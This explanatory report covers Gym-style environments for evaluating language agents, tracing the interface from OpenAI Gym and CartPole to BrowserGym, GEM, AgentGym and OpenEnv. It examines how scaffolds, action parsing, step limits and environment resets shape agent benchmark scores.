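# Gym-style environments for evaluating language agents

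## What OpenAI Gym standardised, and what a language agent is

A Gym-style environment is a program that an AI system acts on through two commands. `reset` puts the program into a starting state, and `step` submits one action and returns the result. The name comes from OpenAI Gym, an open-source Python library that OpenAI released in 2016 for reinforcement learning research. Researchers now use the same pattern to test language agents, which use a large language model to browse websites, write code or operate office software. The two commands have hardly changed in ten years, but the agents that issue them have changed a great deal, and some of Gym's design choices suit language agents less well than they suited the earlier kind.

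### Reinforcement learning and the Gym loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. An agent takes an action in an environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. This repeats many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) confines its library to the episodic form of the problem, in which experience is divided into separate attempts, or episodes. Each episode starts from a randomly chosen state and runs until the environment reaches a terminal state. The goal is to achieve a high expected total reward per episode after as few episodes as possible.

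CartPole, a small task from the library's early days, gives an idea of the scale. A simulated cart has a pole standing on it. The observation is four numbers, which describe positions and velocities, and the agent has two possible actions, a push to the left or a push to the right. In the current version of the library a whole episode takes a few lines of Python:

```python
env = gymnasium.make("CartPole-v1")
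observation, info = env.reset(seed=7)
finished = False
while not finished:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
```

The researcher supplies the `agent` object. The seed is a number that fixes the environment's random choices. Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym. Its reference documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, describes `info` as a dictionary of diagnostics for debugging and logging. `info` may contain variables left out of the observation, so a careful tester doesn't pass it to the agent.

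Before Gym, reinforcement learning benchmarks included the Arcade Learning Environment, for Atari games, and RLLab, for continuous control. Brockman and colleagues wanted to combine the best of these in one package with a single interface. The first release included multi-digit addition, Atari games, Go and simulated robots. A researcher could write the interaction loop once and switch tasks by changing the environment's name.

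### The decision process underneath

The mathematical model behind the two commands is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the environment depends only on its present state and the action, whatever happened earlier. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives that state itself, only an observation that depends on it. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, write the process as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ) and match its parts to the interface:

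| Part | Meaning | Place in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of environment states | inside the environment |
| A | the set of actions | the action space |
| T(s, a) | the probabilities of each next state | inside `step` |
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a | inside `step`, which returns it |
| Ω | the set of possible observations | the observation space |
| O(s) | the probabilities of each observation in state s | inside `reset` and `step` |
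| μ | the probabilities of each starting state | inside `reset` |

A call to `reset` draws a state s from μ and returns a sample from O(s). A call to `step(a)` draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), then returns a sample from O(s′) and the reward R(s, a, s′). The usual aim in training is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

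Text adventures make the hidden state easy to picture. The opening screen of Zork (1980) describes a field, a white house and a small mailbox. The leaflet inside the mailbox is already part of the environment state, but the player learns of it only by typing a command to open the mailbox. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018) treats such games as POMDPs and points out how little a single observation may reveal. The game can reply "taken" whether the agent picks up a blue key or a red apple, so the agent must remember its command to know which one it holds. The Gym interface doesn't provide this memory, so the agent has to supply it.

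### Termination and truncation

A decision process can in theory run forever, but experiments stop, through either termination or truncation. Termination ends an episode because of the state the environment has reached, typically success or failure at the task. Truncation ends it because it reached a limit, usually a maximum number of steps. The Farama Foundation's documentation defines truncation slightly more broadly than Towers and colleagues do, and includes any stopping condition outside the decision process, such as a robot leaving the simulation area. The 2016 version of Gym used a single flag, `done`, for both, which version 0.26 replaced with the two separate flags in the code above.

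The reason for the change is that many algorithms estimate the value V(s) of a state, which is the discounted reward still to come from it. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, a simple algorithm moves its estimate for the earlier state towards a target of r + γV(s′). If s′ is terminal, no more reward can follow, so V(s′) is zero and the target is r alone. If a time limit cut the episode off at s′, more reward could have followed, so the target must still include γV(s′). `done` is true in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only that flag has no way to select the correct target.

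Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap counts as termination, the agent should drive for exactly that many laps. It can cross the line at a speed and angle that would put it into the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the end of the last lap counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it takes the final corner more safely and earns less reward in the laps actually run.

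Even in an evaluation with no training, and so no value estimates to distort, it matters whether an episode ended at a terminal state or at a step limit, because the terminal state is part of the task while the tester chooses the step limit.

### Five design decisions

Brockman and colleagues describe five design decisions behind OpenAI Gym, based on their own work with reinforcement learning algorithms and on earlier benchmark collections.

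Gym defines an interface for environments but not for agents, because researchers write learning agents in different styles and a compulsory agent class would have favoured one of them. In an online style, the agent receives the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag at every step and updates itself immediately. In a batch style, it receives only the observation, while separate code collects the rewards and computes an update later. Leaving the agent undefined did little harm at the time, since the agent was mostly the learning algorithm under comparison. A language agent, however, contains a good deal of hand-written scaffolding, which has its own effect on the score.

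The designers also wanted attention to sample complexity, the amount of experience an algorithm needs, alongside final performance, the average reward per episode once learning is complete. They worried that anyone can raise final performance with more computation, so a table of final scores would rank computing budgets. They proposed a simple measure of learning time, the number of episodes until average performance passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They conceded that such thresholds are ad hoc and differ for each environment. The measure also assumes that the agent starts out knowing nothing, which is not true of any language model.

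Another problem was overfitting, which means tuning an algorithm until it does well on the test problems and on little else. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the organisers of a benchmark can guard against this by hiding the correct answers to a test set. Reinforcement learning had no easy equivalent, because organisers would have had to run every contestant's code on environments that the contestant had never seen. Brockman and colleagues therefore asked for peer review instead of competition, although the Gym website had scoreboards and was partly inspired by the machine-learning contests on Kaggle. Users were to attach a write-up with their algorithm, its parameters and a link to the source code. The safeguard depended entirely on other people reading and rerunning that code to reproduce the result and judge whether the algorithm had overfitted.

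Gym put a version number in each environment's name, so a change to `CartPole-v0` produces `CartPole-v1`. Scores from before and after a change are not comparable, and without the version number, nobody comparing scores from two papers would notice. Gymnasium keeps this convention for every environment in its registry. It works well for a physics simulation, whose maintainers control all the code that affects the result, but a live website can change without anyone touching the benchmark.

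Of the paper's design decisions, monitoring by default gets the least justification. Every environment came with a Monitor that logged each call to `step` and `reset` and could record video at intervals. Users could plot learning curves from these logs and post the curves and videos to the website. Besides being convenient, the Monitor supports two of the other decisions. Counting resets gives the number of episodes, which is needed to measure sample complexity, and reviewers can do more with a curve and a video than with a single number. For a CartPole run, the calls that the Monitor logged contained most of what there was to know.

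### Language agents and scaffolds

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. A language model on its own does not quite fit this definition, because it takes text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can request that a command be run but cannot run it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses "language agent" for a system that uses a language model to interact with the world. In the basic form, software runs a loop that turns each observation into text and uses the model to choose the next action. More elaborate versions also use the model to plan, reason and manage a long-term memory.

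That software is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Other sources use the term differently. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) limits "scaffolding" to what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and uses "harness" for the code that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and decides when to stop. It also notes that some people call everything except the model a harness. In this report, "scaffold" covers both layers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the scaffold from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together.

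In one step of a coding agent's work, the environment state includes every file on the machine and every running process. The observation might be the error message from a failed test. The scaffold combines that message with the task instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever it retains of the earlier exchange. The result is the context, which is the text and images that the model receives in one call. The model writes some reasoning and a request to edit a file. The scaffold extracts the request from the reply, turns it into an action and submits it. In CartPole, the observation went straight into the agent's network, so there was no need to distinguish observation from context.

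Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, give this a formal shape. They add an instruction space U to the decision process, since a language agent learns its task from words and not only from rewards. At each step the model first writes a thought h and then an action a, so its policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to what it does next, splits into two factors:

π(hₜ, aₜ | e, u, cₜ₋₁) = π(hₜ | e, u, cₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | e, u, cₜ₋₁, hₜ)

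The symbol e stands for the environment, u for the instruction and cₜ₋₁ for the history of thoughts, actions and observations so far. The thought doesn't change the environment, but the action depends on the thought. The history appears on both sides of the equation, and in practice the scaffold determines how much of it is included in the model's input.

The boundary between the scaffold and the environment depends partly on how developers package their code. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) provides wrappers, small pieces of code around an environment, that set what counts as the observation: the latest output alone, all outputs so far, all outputs together with the agent's actions, or a summary. Another project could put the same code in the scaffold. Two evaluations with identical `reset` and `step` commands can therefore give the model quite different text to read.

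The formalism also leaves open what counts as one action. If every token (a word or part of a word) is an action, an episode runs to thousands of steps, and it is hard to assign a reward to each token. If a whole reply is an action, an exchange with a tool becomes an episode of several steps. Some researchers treat the entire interaction as a single action, which suits certain training algorithms but in effect fixes the discount factor γ at 1, so the agent gains nothing by finishing early. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of γ by treating each reply as an action and training a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints that the target was larger or smaller. As they lowered γ, the model needed fewer guesses, approaching the log₂ 50 (about 5.6) that binary search achieves.

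### How the pattern reached language agents

Within the year, OpenAI tried to extend Gym to ordinary software with a platform called Universe. According to OpenAI's *Universe* page, the platform could turn any existing program into a Gym environment without special access to the program's internals. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, announced the launch of Universe on 5 December 2016 in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, and took the effort behind it as a sign that strategic competition in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation.

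A year later, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to the web, with agents that used low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions in plain language and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites. Because websites change, which would make results from different times hard to compare, the researchers stored the web traffic and replayed it as an offline approximation of each site. The agents completed a range of the tasks but performed far worse than people. The project still had an influence at OpenAI years later. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes Casey Chu, a developer of the company's ChatGPT agent, as saying that the agent's computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

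In text games, both the observations and the actions are language. Côté and colleagues built TextWorld to generate games of adjustable difficulty, because hand-written ones like Zork were too hard for the learning algorithms of 2018. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) returned to the hand-written games and introduced Jericho, a Gym-like interface for them. These games are difficult because a vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred change anything at a given moment. Using sentence templates with blanks reduces the number to around 98 million. Across 32 games, an agent that picked commands at random from a short list earned 1.8% of the available score on average. The best learning agent earned 10.7%, even though Jericho gave it a list of the valid commands at each turn. Hausknecht and colleagues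 called such help a handicap and reported which handicaps each algorithm used. The same practice would be useful for scaffolds.

Those agents lacked common sense. Hausknecht and colleagues note that a program without experience of the world has no reason to open a chest rather than eat it. A large language model learns this kind of knowledge from its training text. Sumers and colleagues identify this as the model's main contribution to agent design, because it lets an agent attempt an unfamiliar task without long trial and error. Once models could do this, researchers needed environments mainly for testing, and they built many, each with its own code.

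*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes research silos with incompatible implementations. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues brought a number of web benchmarks under the Gymnasium interface, including MiniWoB, which goes back to Shi and colleagues, and ran six models on six benchmarks. On WorkArena L2, a set of office-software tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 39.1%, followed by GPT-4o at 8.5%. The models are long out of date, but such a broad comparison would have been laborious without a shared interface. The paper says that the interaction can be conceptualised as a POMDP. This cautious wording is right, because nobody can write down the transition function T for a browser connected to the internet, whereas T for CartPole is a few lines of physics. For the browser, the formalism serves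 as a way of talking about the system.

AgentGym, by Xi and colleagues, covered a wider range in the same year, with 14 environments and 89 types of task, from web shopping to household simulations. The environments often need conflicting software, so AgentGym runs each one as a separate web service. GEM, from 2025, is the closest to OpenAI Gym, even in its environment names, such as `game:GuessTheNumber-v0`, and supports training as well as evaluation.

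The most recent attempt at a common standard is OpenEnv, which Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* introduced in October 2025, with plans to connect it to a training library from Meta. A committee that includes Nvidia and Hugging Face took over its coordination in June 2026 (Hugging Face, *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, 2026). OpenEnv packages environments in containers, which are sealed bundles of software that run the same way on any machine, and gives them three commands, `reset`, `step` and `state`. Its documentation (Hugging Face, *OpenEnv*) still labels the project experimental, with an interface that may change. In the 2016 Gym library, the reward was part of the environment, as R is part of the decision process, but the OpenEnv committee leaves other libraries to define rewards and scoring rules. Two laboratories can therefore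 run the same version of an environment and count different things as success.

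## How a step works when actions and observations are text

In the CartPole loop, a single call to `agent.act` turned the observation into an action. For a language agent, three lines take its place, because the scaffold has to build a context before the model call and find an action in the reply afterwards:

```python
observation, info = env.reset()
finished = False
while not finished:
    context = scaffold.build_context(observation)
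    reply = model.generate(context)
    action = scaffold.parse(reply)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
```

Any of these lines can lose information or fail outright, and frameworks handle these problems differently. BrowserGym, the web framework by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, is a good example of a whole step because each conversion is documented separately.

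### From a web page to a context

BrowserGym runs a real Chromium browser and controls it through Playwright, a browser automation library. A chat window next to the browser holds the user's instruction. After each action, the environment returns the current page in three forms. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the browser's complete tree of the page's HTML elements. The accessibility tree is a smaller tree, of the kind screen readers use, that gives each element's role, name and state. The screenshot shows what both trees leave out, such as colours, pictures and whether one element covers another. The observation also contains the titles and addresses of all open tabs, the chat messages, and any error from the last action.

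BrowserGym adds an identifier, called a `bid`, to every element in both trees. In the accessibility tree, part of an order form then looks roughly like this:

```
[a237] combobox 'Quantity' value='1', visible
    [a238] menuitem '1'
    ...
    [a243] menuitem '6'
```

The model can use the identifier to specify exactly one element, as a person would by pointing. BrowserGym also provides each element's position in pixels and how much of it is visible, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that works from screenshots can use the positions to draw labelled boxes on the image so that its model can also answer with an identifier. This technique is called Set-of-Marks prompting.

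The environment passes on the DOM and the accessibility tree almost unaltered, and the scaffold decides which of them to use and how to write them out. Length alone makes this decision necessary, since an accessibility tree can run to more than 100,000 tokens and a page's raw HTML to more than a million. AgentLab, the companion toolkit to BrowserGym, has a function that shrinks the prompt piece by piece until it fits a chosen limit, for instance by dropping older steps or cutting off the bottom of the page. Cutting the end off the whole prompt instead would usually remove the examples of how to format an answer. Shortening the page can also remove a button that the agent needs.

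For their main experiments, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues gave AgentLab's default agent the accessibility tree, with tags for visible and clickable elements. They left out the HTML and used screenshots only for a benchmark whose tasks depend on images. Their totals for the other benchmarks imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 9,600 tokens per step and generated about 150, so nearly all the text in a step was input.

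The form of that input can make a large difference to a model's score. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlyphBench*, a collection of more than 360 game tasks for language models, using Craftax, a survival game played on a grid. They presented the game as an image, as its original text output, and as a grid of symbols with a legend. The original text lists all 99 cells of the current view by their coordinates. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the symbol grid, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with the list of coordinates.

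These are averages of only five episodes each. The symbol version also states the player's absolute position, which the list omits, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. The effect was less consistent on four games from another collection, BALROG, where symbol grids raised the average score in 12 of 20 model-game pairings, made no difference in five and lowered it in three. Still, giving one model a list of coordinates and another a map means giving them different tests, even when the program behind `step` is identical.

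### From a reply to an action

The default agent prompts the model to reply in two tagged parts, some reasoning and then a single action. The scaffold's parser extracts the action. If it can't find one, the scaffold prompts the model again, and after four failed attempts in a row the task counts as failed. The retries happen inside the agent, before the environment has received anything, so they use tokens but don't count as steps.

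At the lowest level, a BrowserGym action is Python code, which the environment executes with access to the Playwright object that controls the page. This gives researchers an unrestricted action space, but it also means running whatever code a model writes. The tester can therefore supply an `action_mapping` function, which converts the agent's action into the Python code to run. The function can define a small command language and reject everything outside it.

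The default mapping accepts a set of high-level primitives. To upvote a post on a forum page in raw Python, an agent has to find the right form in the page's HTML and then the first button inside that form. With the primitives, it writes `click("169")`, or `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)` if it works from coordinates. Other primitives fill in a text field, choose from a menu, open a tab, wait, or send the user a message. The `report_infeasible` primitive ends the episode with an explanation of why the agent considers the task impossible. CartPole's agent has no action for declaring an episode over.

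### A failed click and its correction

An action can have the right form and still fail on the page. For example, a search engine's list of suggestions may cover the search button and block a click on it. Playwright then raises an error, and BrowserGym catches it, copies the message into the `last_action_error` field of the next observation and continues the episode. It does the same when `action_mapping` can't convert an action. In CartPole, an action other than 0 or 1 is a bug in the researcher's code, so it's fine for the program to crash. A language agent's mistakes, however, are part of the behaviour being tested, and the agent may be able to use the error message to recover.

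Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe an episode in which this worked. The task, from the office-software benchmark WorkArena L2, was to order six standard laptops from a company's service catalogue, with Adobe Acrobat, Adobe Photoshop and four other programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the catalogue, opened the order form and started to fill it in. It clicked the checkbox for Adobe Acrobat, but the click had no effect because the checkbox's label intercepted it. In its next reply, Claude identified this as the cause, found the label in the accessibility tree under the identifier `a184`, and proposed clicking that instead. The second click ticked the box, and Claude completed the order correctly.

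GPT-4o failed the same task on the same form. To change the quantity from 1 to 6, it clicked on the menu item `a243`, but this kind of menu needs the `select_option` primitive, so the click failed and the quantity stayed at 1. In its next reply, GPT-4o moved on to the checkboxes as if the quantity had been changed, and the agent eventually ordered one laptop instead of six.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues trace this to the model's own earlier reasoning, which the scaffold repeats in every context. The scaffold's settings probably made the mistake harder to notice later because they kept all of the agent's past reasoning but only the most recent error. Any error message from the failed click would have been in the context only for GPT-4o's next reply. That reply said the quantity was now 6, and this statement stayed in every later context.

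The two runs are weak evidence that Claude is generally better at recovering from errors, and GPT-4o might have recovered with a different scaffold. But they show that feedback in the observation helps only if the model acts on it immediately or the scaffold keeps it available.

### What other frameworks do with a bad reply

The *GymEnv* documentation page for Verifiers, an open-source library for training and testing language models, describes an adapter that connects a model to existing Gym environments. The user supplies one function, `obs_to_text`, to turn observations into text, and another, `action_parser`, to turn replies into actions. In the CartPole example, the model receives four labeled numbers and has to choose 0 for left or 1 for right. The example parser first looks for a 0 anywhere in the reply, and looks for a 1 only if there is no 0. If a model replies, "The pole angle is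 0.031, so I choose 1," the parser finds the 0 in the angle and returns the action for left. This is only sample code, but the error would be hard to spot in a table of scores because it would look as if the model were bad at balancing the pole.

If the parser finds neither digit, the adapter ends the episode and gives no reward for that step. CartPole awards a point for every step that the pole stays up, so a formatting error at step 40 produces almost the same score as a pole that fell at step 40. The adapter returns an error message, but the episode has already ended.

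The same page has a more forgiving example, a small text adventure whose parser accepts any string. An unknown command uses up one of the player's ten steps, and the game responds with a list of valid commands. In GlyphBench, each task has a fixed list of named actions, and an invalid reply also uses up a turn without making progress.

This rule affects how to interpret episode length. On GlyphBench's 303 standard tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 23.9 turns per episode, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72.8. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the stronger model goes directly to its goals while the weaker one repeats unproductive actions. That is plausible, but turns lost to invalid replies would also lengthen an episode, and average length doesn't distinguish those turns from unproductive actions.

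OpenEnv checks the form of an action before the environment acts on it. The agent and the environment are separate programs that exchange messages over a network, and Hugging Face's *Concepts* explains that each environment defines its own type of action. A coding environment, for example, accepts a `CodeAction`, which has a field for the code to run. According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, the server checks every incoming message against this definition and raises a validation error if the message doesn't fit. This catches a missing field or a number in place of text, but not a program that does the wrong thing, because any string is a valid value for the `code` field. The server's response contains an observation, a reward, metadata and a single `done` flag, which brings back the ambiguity between termination and truncation that Gym removed in version 0.26.

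A network connection also introduces failures unrelated to the agent. Some OpenEnv environments offer their actions as tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. For these, Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* lists five kinds of error: an unknown tool, invalid arguments, a failure inside the tool, a failed connection and a timeout (after 30 seconds by default). The first two are usually the agent's fault, while a failed connection is usually the infrastructure's. The documentation recommends distinguishing between the error types when assigning rewards. Evaluations need the same distinction, because otherwise an agent will lose marks when a server is slow.

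GEM, by Liu and colleagues, keeps Gym's `reset` and `step` almost unchanged and puts tools in wrappers around the environment. The Python wrapper looks for a block of code in the model's reply, runs it, and returns the printed output or the error message as the next observation. With this wrapper, a mathematics problem that would otherwise take one reply becomes an episode of several steps.

The extra steps do not automatically improve results, because the wrapper only makes the action available and the model still has to learn when to use it. Access to Python lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 10.0 to 6.7, a difference of one problem in thirty. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 16.7 without the tool and 30.0 with it.

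### What counts as one step

These frameworks all have a command called `step`, but it covers different amounts of work.

| Framework | What one step contains | Model calls | After an unusable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym with AgentLab's default agent | one action | one to four | new attempts at no cost in steps; the fourth failure ends the task |
| Verifiers adapter for Gym | one parsed action | one | the episode ends |
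| GlyphBench | one named action | one, plus separate calls for memory in some scaffolds | the turn is lost |
| OpenEnv with MCP tools | one tool call | one reply may supply several steps | the observation contains a typed error |
| OpenEnv, proposed wrapper for a complete agent | one conversational turn | any number | depends on the agent inside |

OpenEnv allows one action per step during training and evaluation (Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode*), so if a model requests three tool calls in one reply, they take three steps. AgentLab has an optional setting that lets an agent perform several actions in one step. In OpenEnv, even a request for the list of available tools goes through `step`, so an agent that has to ask for the list makes an extra call compared with one whose scaffold puts it in the prompt. OpenEnv also has a direct route to the tools, intended for live services,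 which bypasses rewards, step counts and the end of the episode. If an agent used this route during an evaluation, the record of what it did would be incomplete.

The last row of the table is the most extreme case. Many agents are now complete programs that call the model, run tools and manage their own memory. One design for OpenEnv wraps such a program so that each `step` sends it a message and waits for it to finish its turn, which could be one short answer or an hour of work. In June 2026, Hugging Face still listed full support for such agents among OpenEnv's upcoming work.

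Differences like these make step counts hard to compare. Suppose a form has six fields and a submit button. An agent with one primitive per step needs seven steps. An agent that writes raw Python can do everything in one action, and an agent program can do it in a single turn, but these lower counts don't measure skill.

A step limit is informative only together with the action set. For WorkArena L2, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues set a limit of 50 steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 33.8 on average, fairly close to the limit. In one episode, the agent typed the word "Cost" into a search box with a single `fill` action. With only mouse clicks and single key presses, the same entry would have taken five steps, and the agent could have done much less within the limit. A wrapped agent program, on the other hand, might never reach a limit of 50 turns. Limits on tokens, money or time are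 easier to transfer between frameworks, although they depend on the model's speed and price.

The turn limit can also influence how an agent behaves after training. Liu and colleagues point out that some training methods don't reward finishing early, so researchers who use them adjust the maximum number of turns until the agent works efficiently. An agent trained this way has adapted to one particular limit.

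WebLINX is at the other end of the scale, with a limit of one step. It consists of recorded web sessions, and BrowserGym treats every recorded action as a separate task. The agent predicts what the person did next, receives credit for a full or partial match, and the episode ends. WebLINX uses the same interface as the other benchmarks, but its agents never observe the results of their actions. This kind of test could not have shown the difference between Claude and GPT-4o on the laptop order, because both models' first clicks were wrong.

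### Where the likeness to Gym weakens

CartPole's state does not change between calls to `step`, so a slow agent faces the same problem as a fast one. A web page, however, may keep loading while the model writes its reply. On WebArena, a set of tasks on replicas of shopping, social media and software development sites, an average step with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 12.2 seconds, including 7.6 seconds spent in the environment. BrowserGym has a `noop` primitive that only waits, and the default prompt includes advice to type a few characters into certain fields and wait until the next step to handle the suggestions. The next state therefore depends on elapsed time as well as on the action. The decision process can account for this by including the clock in the state, but then the model's speed affects the result.

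A random policy is also less useful as a baseline when actions are text. In Gym, an environment declares its action space, and one line of code draws a random action from it. The random score is a useful baseline because an algorithm that does no better on CartPole than random pushes has learned nothing. GEM also has a function for random actions, which Liu and colleagues use in their sample loop as a placeholder for the model. Random actions still make sense in a game about guessing a number between 1 and 50.

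A random-agent baseline makes very little sense for open-ended text. Suppose the correct answer is "Cost" and a random agent has already selected the right search box and is restricted to four-letter strings. There are 52⁴ such strings in upper and lower case, so the agent would type the answer about once in 7.3 million attempts. Random agents will score close to zero on all but the simplest web tasks, and so will many useless agents that are not random.

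Researchers can make the random baseline stronger by giving it a list of sensible commands, as Hausknecht and colleagues did for text adventures, but compiling the list solves part of the task. GlyphBench avoids this problem by having agents choose from named actions instead of writing free text. When a task requires free text, a weaker language model in the same scaffold is a more informative baseline than random typing.

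The scaffold also edits the history that the model receives. To account for this, Creus Castanyer and colleagues write the policy as π_θ,η(aₜ | hₜ), where θ is the model's parameters, η is the scaffold and hₜ is the interaction history. Changing η can produce a different policy even if the model stays the same.

Two scaffolds for Craftax give the model different histories. The simpler one continues a conversation and shows the last eight observations and actions at each turn. The other shows the last eight actions and rewards, along with notes on plans, lessons and landmarks. The model revises these notes in separate calls every five steps and after important events. Both scaffolds send the game a single move at each turn.

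Notes can be wrong, so the second scaffold's prompt includes a warning that the model's memory may be out of date and that the current observation takes precedence. The same advice might have helped GPT-4o when it ordered the laptops, since the form in its current observation still showed a quantity of 1.

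## How an environment is returned to the same starting state

Resetting CartPole means drawing four random numbers, each between −0.05 and 0.05 according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page. These numbers completely describe the simulated cart and pole, so overwriting them removes everything left from the previous episode. Calling `reset` with the same seed draws the same four numbers again.

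A tester can't list in advance every change a language agent might make to its environment and then undo them one at a time. An agent in a web shop may leave behind a full basket, a product review and a changed delivery address. On a desktop, it may leave new files, open windows and running programs. In a code repository, it may have edited the source code and also upgraded a library elsewhere on the machine. Testers therefore usually discard the used system and start a fresh one, using methods that differ in how much of the system they replace.

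### Containers and copies of websites

For a website, the simplest method is to run a private copy in a container. The container starts from a stored image, which holds the site's software and database. The agent changes only the running container, so deleting it and starting another from the same image restores the original site, including any user profile the agent rewrote. WebArena's replica sites work this way, in Docker containers. BrowserGym's `prepare_backend()` function checks the server addresses and login details, then carries out whatever reset a benchmark requires.

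This full reset happens between agents, not between tasks. Before each task, BrowserGym runs a much smaller `setup()` function, which starts from a blank page, logs in, creates any data the task needs, opens the first page and returns the instruction. On WebArena, `setup()` doesn't undo the agent's changes to a site's database from earlier tasks, so a review posted in one task could change the correct answer to a later question about the same product.

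To limit the problem, WebArena's tasks come with a dependency graph specifying which tasks must run before others. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues explain that this makes evaluation much slower. A laptop can normally run up to 20 web tasks in parallel, and a server 50 to 100, because most of the computation happens on other machines. The dependencies reduce the number to two to four tasks for WebArena and for VisualWebArena, its counterpart for tasks with images. Agents also have to take turns, with a full reset in between.

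Even when tasks run in the right order, two agents may not start a task from the same state. If an agent posts a review under the wrong product, that review is still there in later tasks, while a more accurate agent starts those tasks without it. In CartPole, a bad episode doesn't affect the next one. Using a fresh copy of the sites for every task would make the tasks similarly independent, but it would take considerable time or memory.

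Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that benchmarks using private copies of websites cover only a few sites, because full replicas of modern websites are very hard to build. Storing individual pages is easier, but the stored set is always incomplete, and an agent can only follow the path the original annotator took.

### Seeds and task variants

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compare the benchmarks in BrowserGym by the number of task templates, by how much a seed can vary each template (its seed diversity), and by the backend, the system that serves the pages:

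| Benchmark | Task templates | Seed diversity | Backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 125 | medium | self-hosted pages |
| WebArena | 812 | none | self-hosted Docker containers |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | none | self-hosted Docker containers |
| WorkArena L1 | 33 | high | ServiceNow demo instance |
| WorkArena L2 | 341 | high | ServiceNow demo instance |
| WorkArena L3 | 341 | high | ServiceNow demo instance |
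| WebLINX | 31,586 | none | none (static dataset) |
| AssistantBench | 214 | none | the open web |

In CartPole, the seed selects the starting state, and the rest of the task stays the same. In WorkArena, the seed can also change the content of the task, and some templates have thousands of configurations. WebArena's tasks are deterministic, so changing the seed does nothing, and the decision process's starting-state distribution μ contains a single state for each task. Running a WebArena task under five seeds would only show how much the agent varies between attempts, since some variation remains even after an identical reset.

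High seed diversity gives some protection against overfitting, because a developer can tune a scaffold on one set of WorkArena seeds and test it on another. WebArena has 812 fixed tasks, so the developer has to set some of them aside for testing. BrowserGym suggests such a split for each benchmark.

A seed controls only the random choices in the task's own code. WorkArena runs on demonstration copies of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office workflows, and a seed can't determine which version of the platform is running. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues expect only minimal differences between runs with the same seed, but warn that changes to these copies can alter results over time.

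### Snapshots and setup scripts

Desktop tasks often begin with a program already open at a particular screen, so resetting them requires restoring the program's running state as well as the files. One solution is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, whose complete state the tester can save as a snapshot.

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes two kinds of saved state. The first, made with Docker's `commit` command or a virtual machine's disk snapshot, saves only what is on disk, so all programs have to start again. Restoring a disk snapshot takes two to five minutes because the machine has to boot. The second, a full snapshot, also saves the memory, the processor's registers and the running programs, and it restores the open windows in about three seconds. Neither kind can undo what the agent did outside the machine, which matters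 if the test system is connected to the real internet.

Full snapshots restore the most state, but Aggarwal and colleagues argue against building environments from them. Developers of earlier benchmarks mostly set up a machine by hand and then saved a snapshot of it. Such a snapshot is hard to inspect, to version like source code, or to reuse in part for another task. Even a small correction means repeating the manual work.

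Gym-Anything builds each environment from a configuration file and three scripts. The first installs the software, the second adds realistic data and settings, and the third prepares the starting state for one task. For the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, the first script can be a single command, and the second script downloads a sample spreadsheet. All LibreOffice tasks share these two scripts, so each task needs only a short third script. Aggarwal and colleagues used this system to build more than 10,000 tasks for 200 applications.

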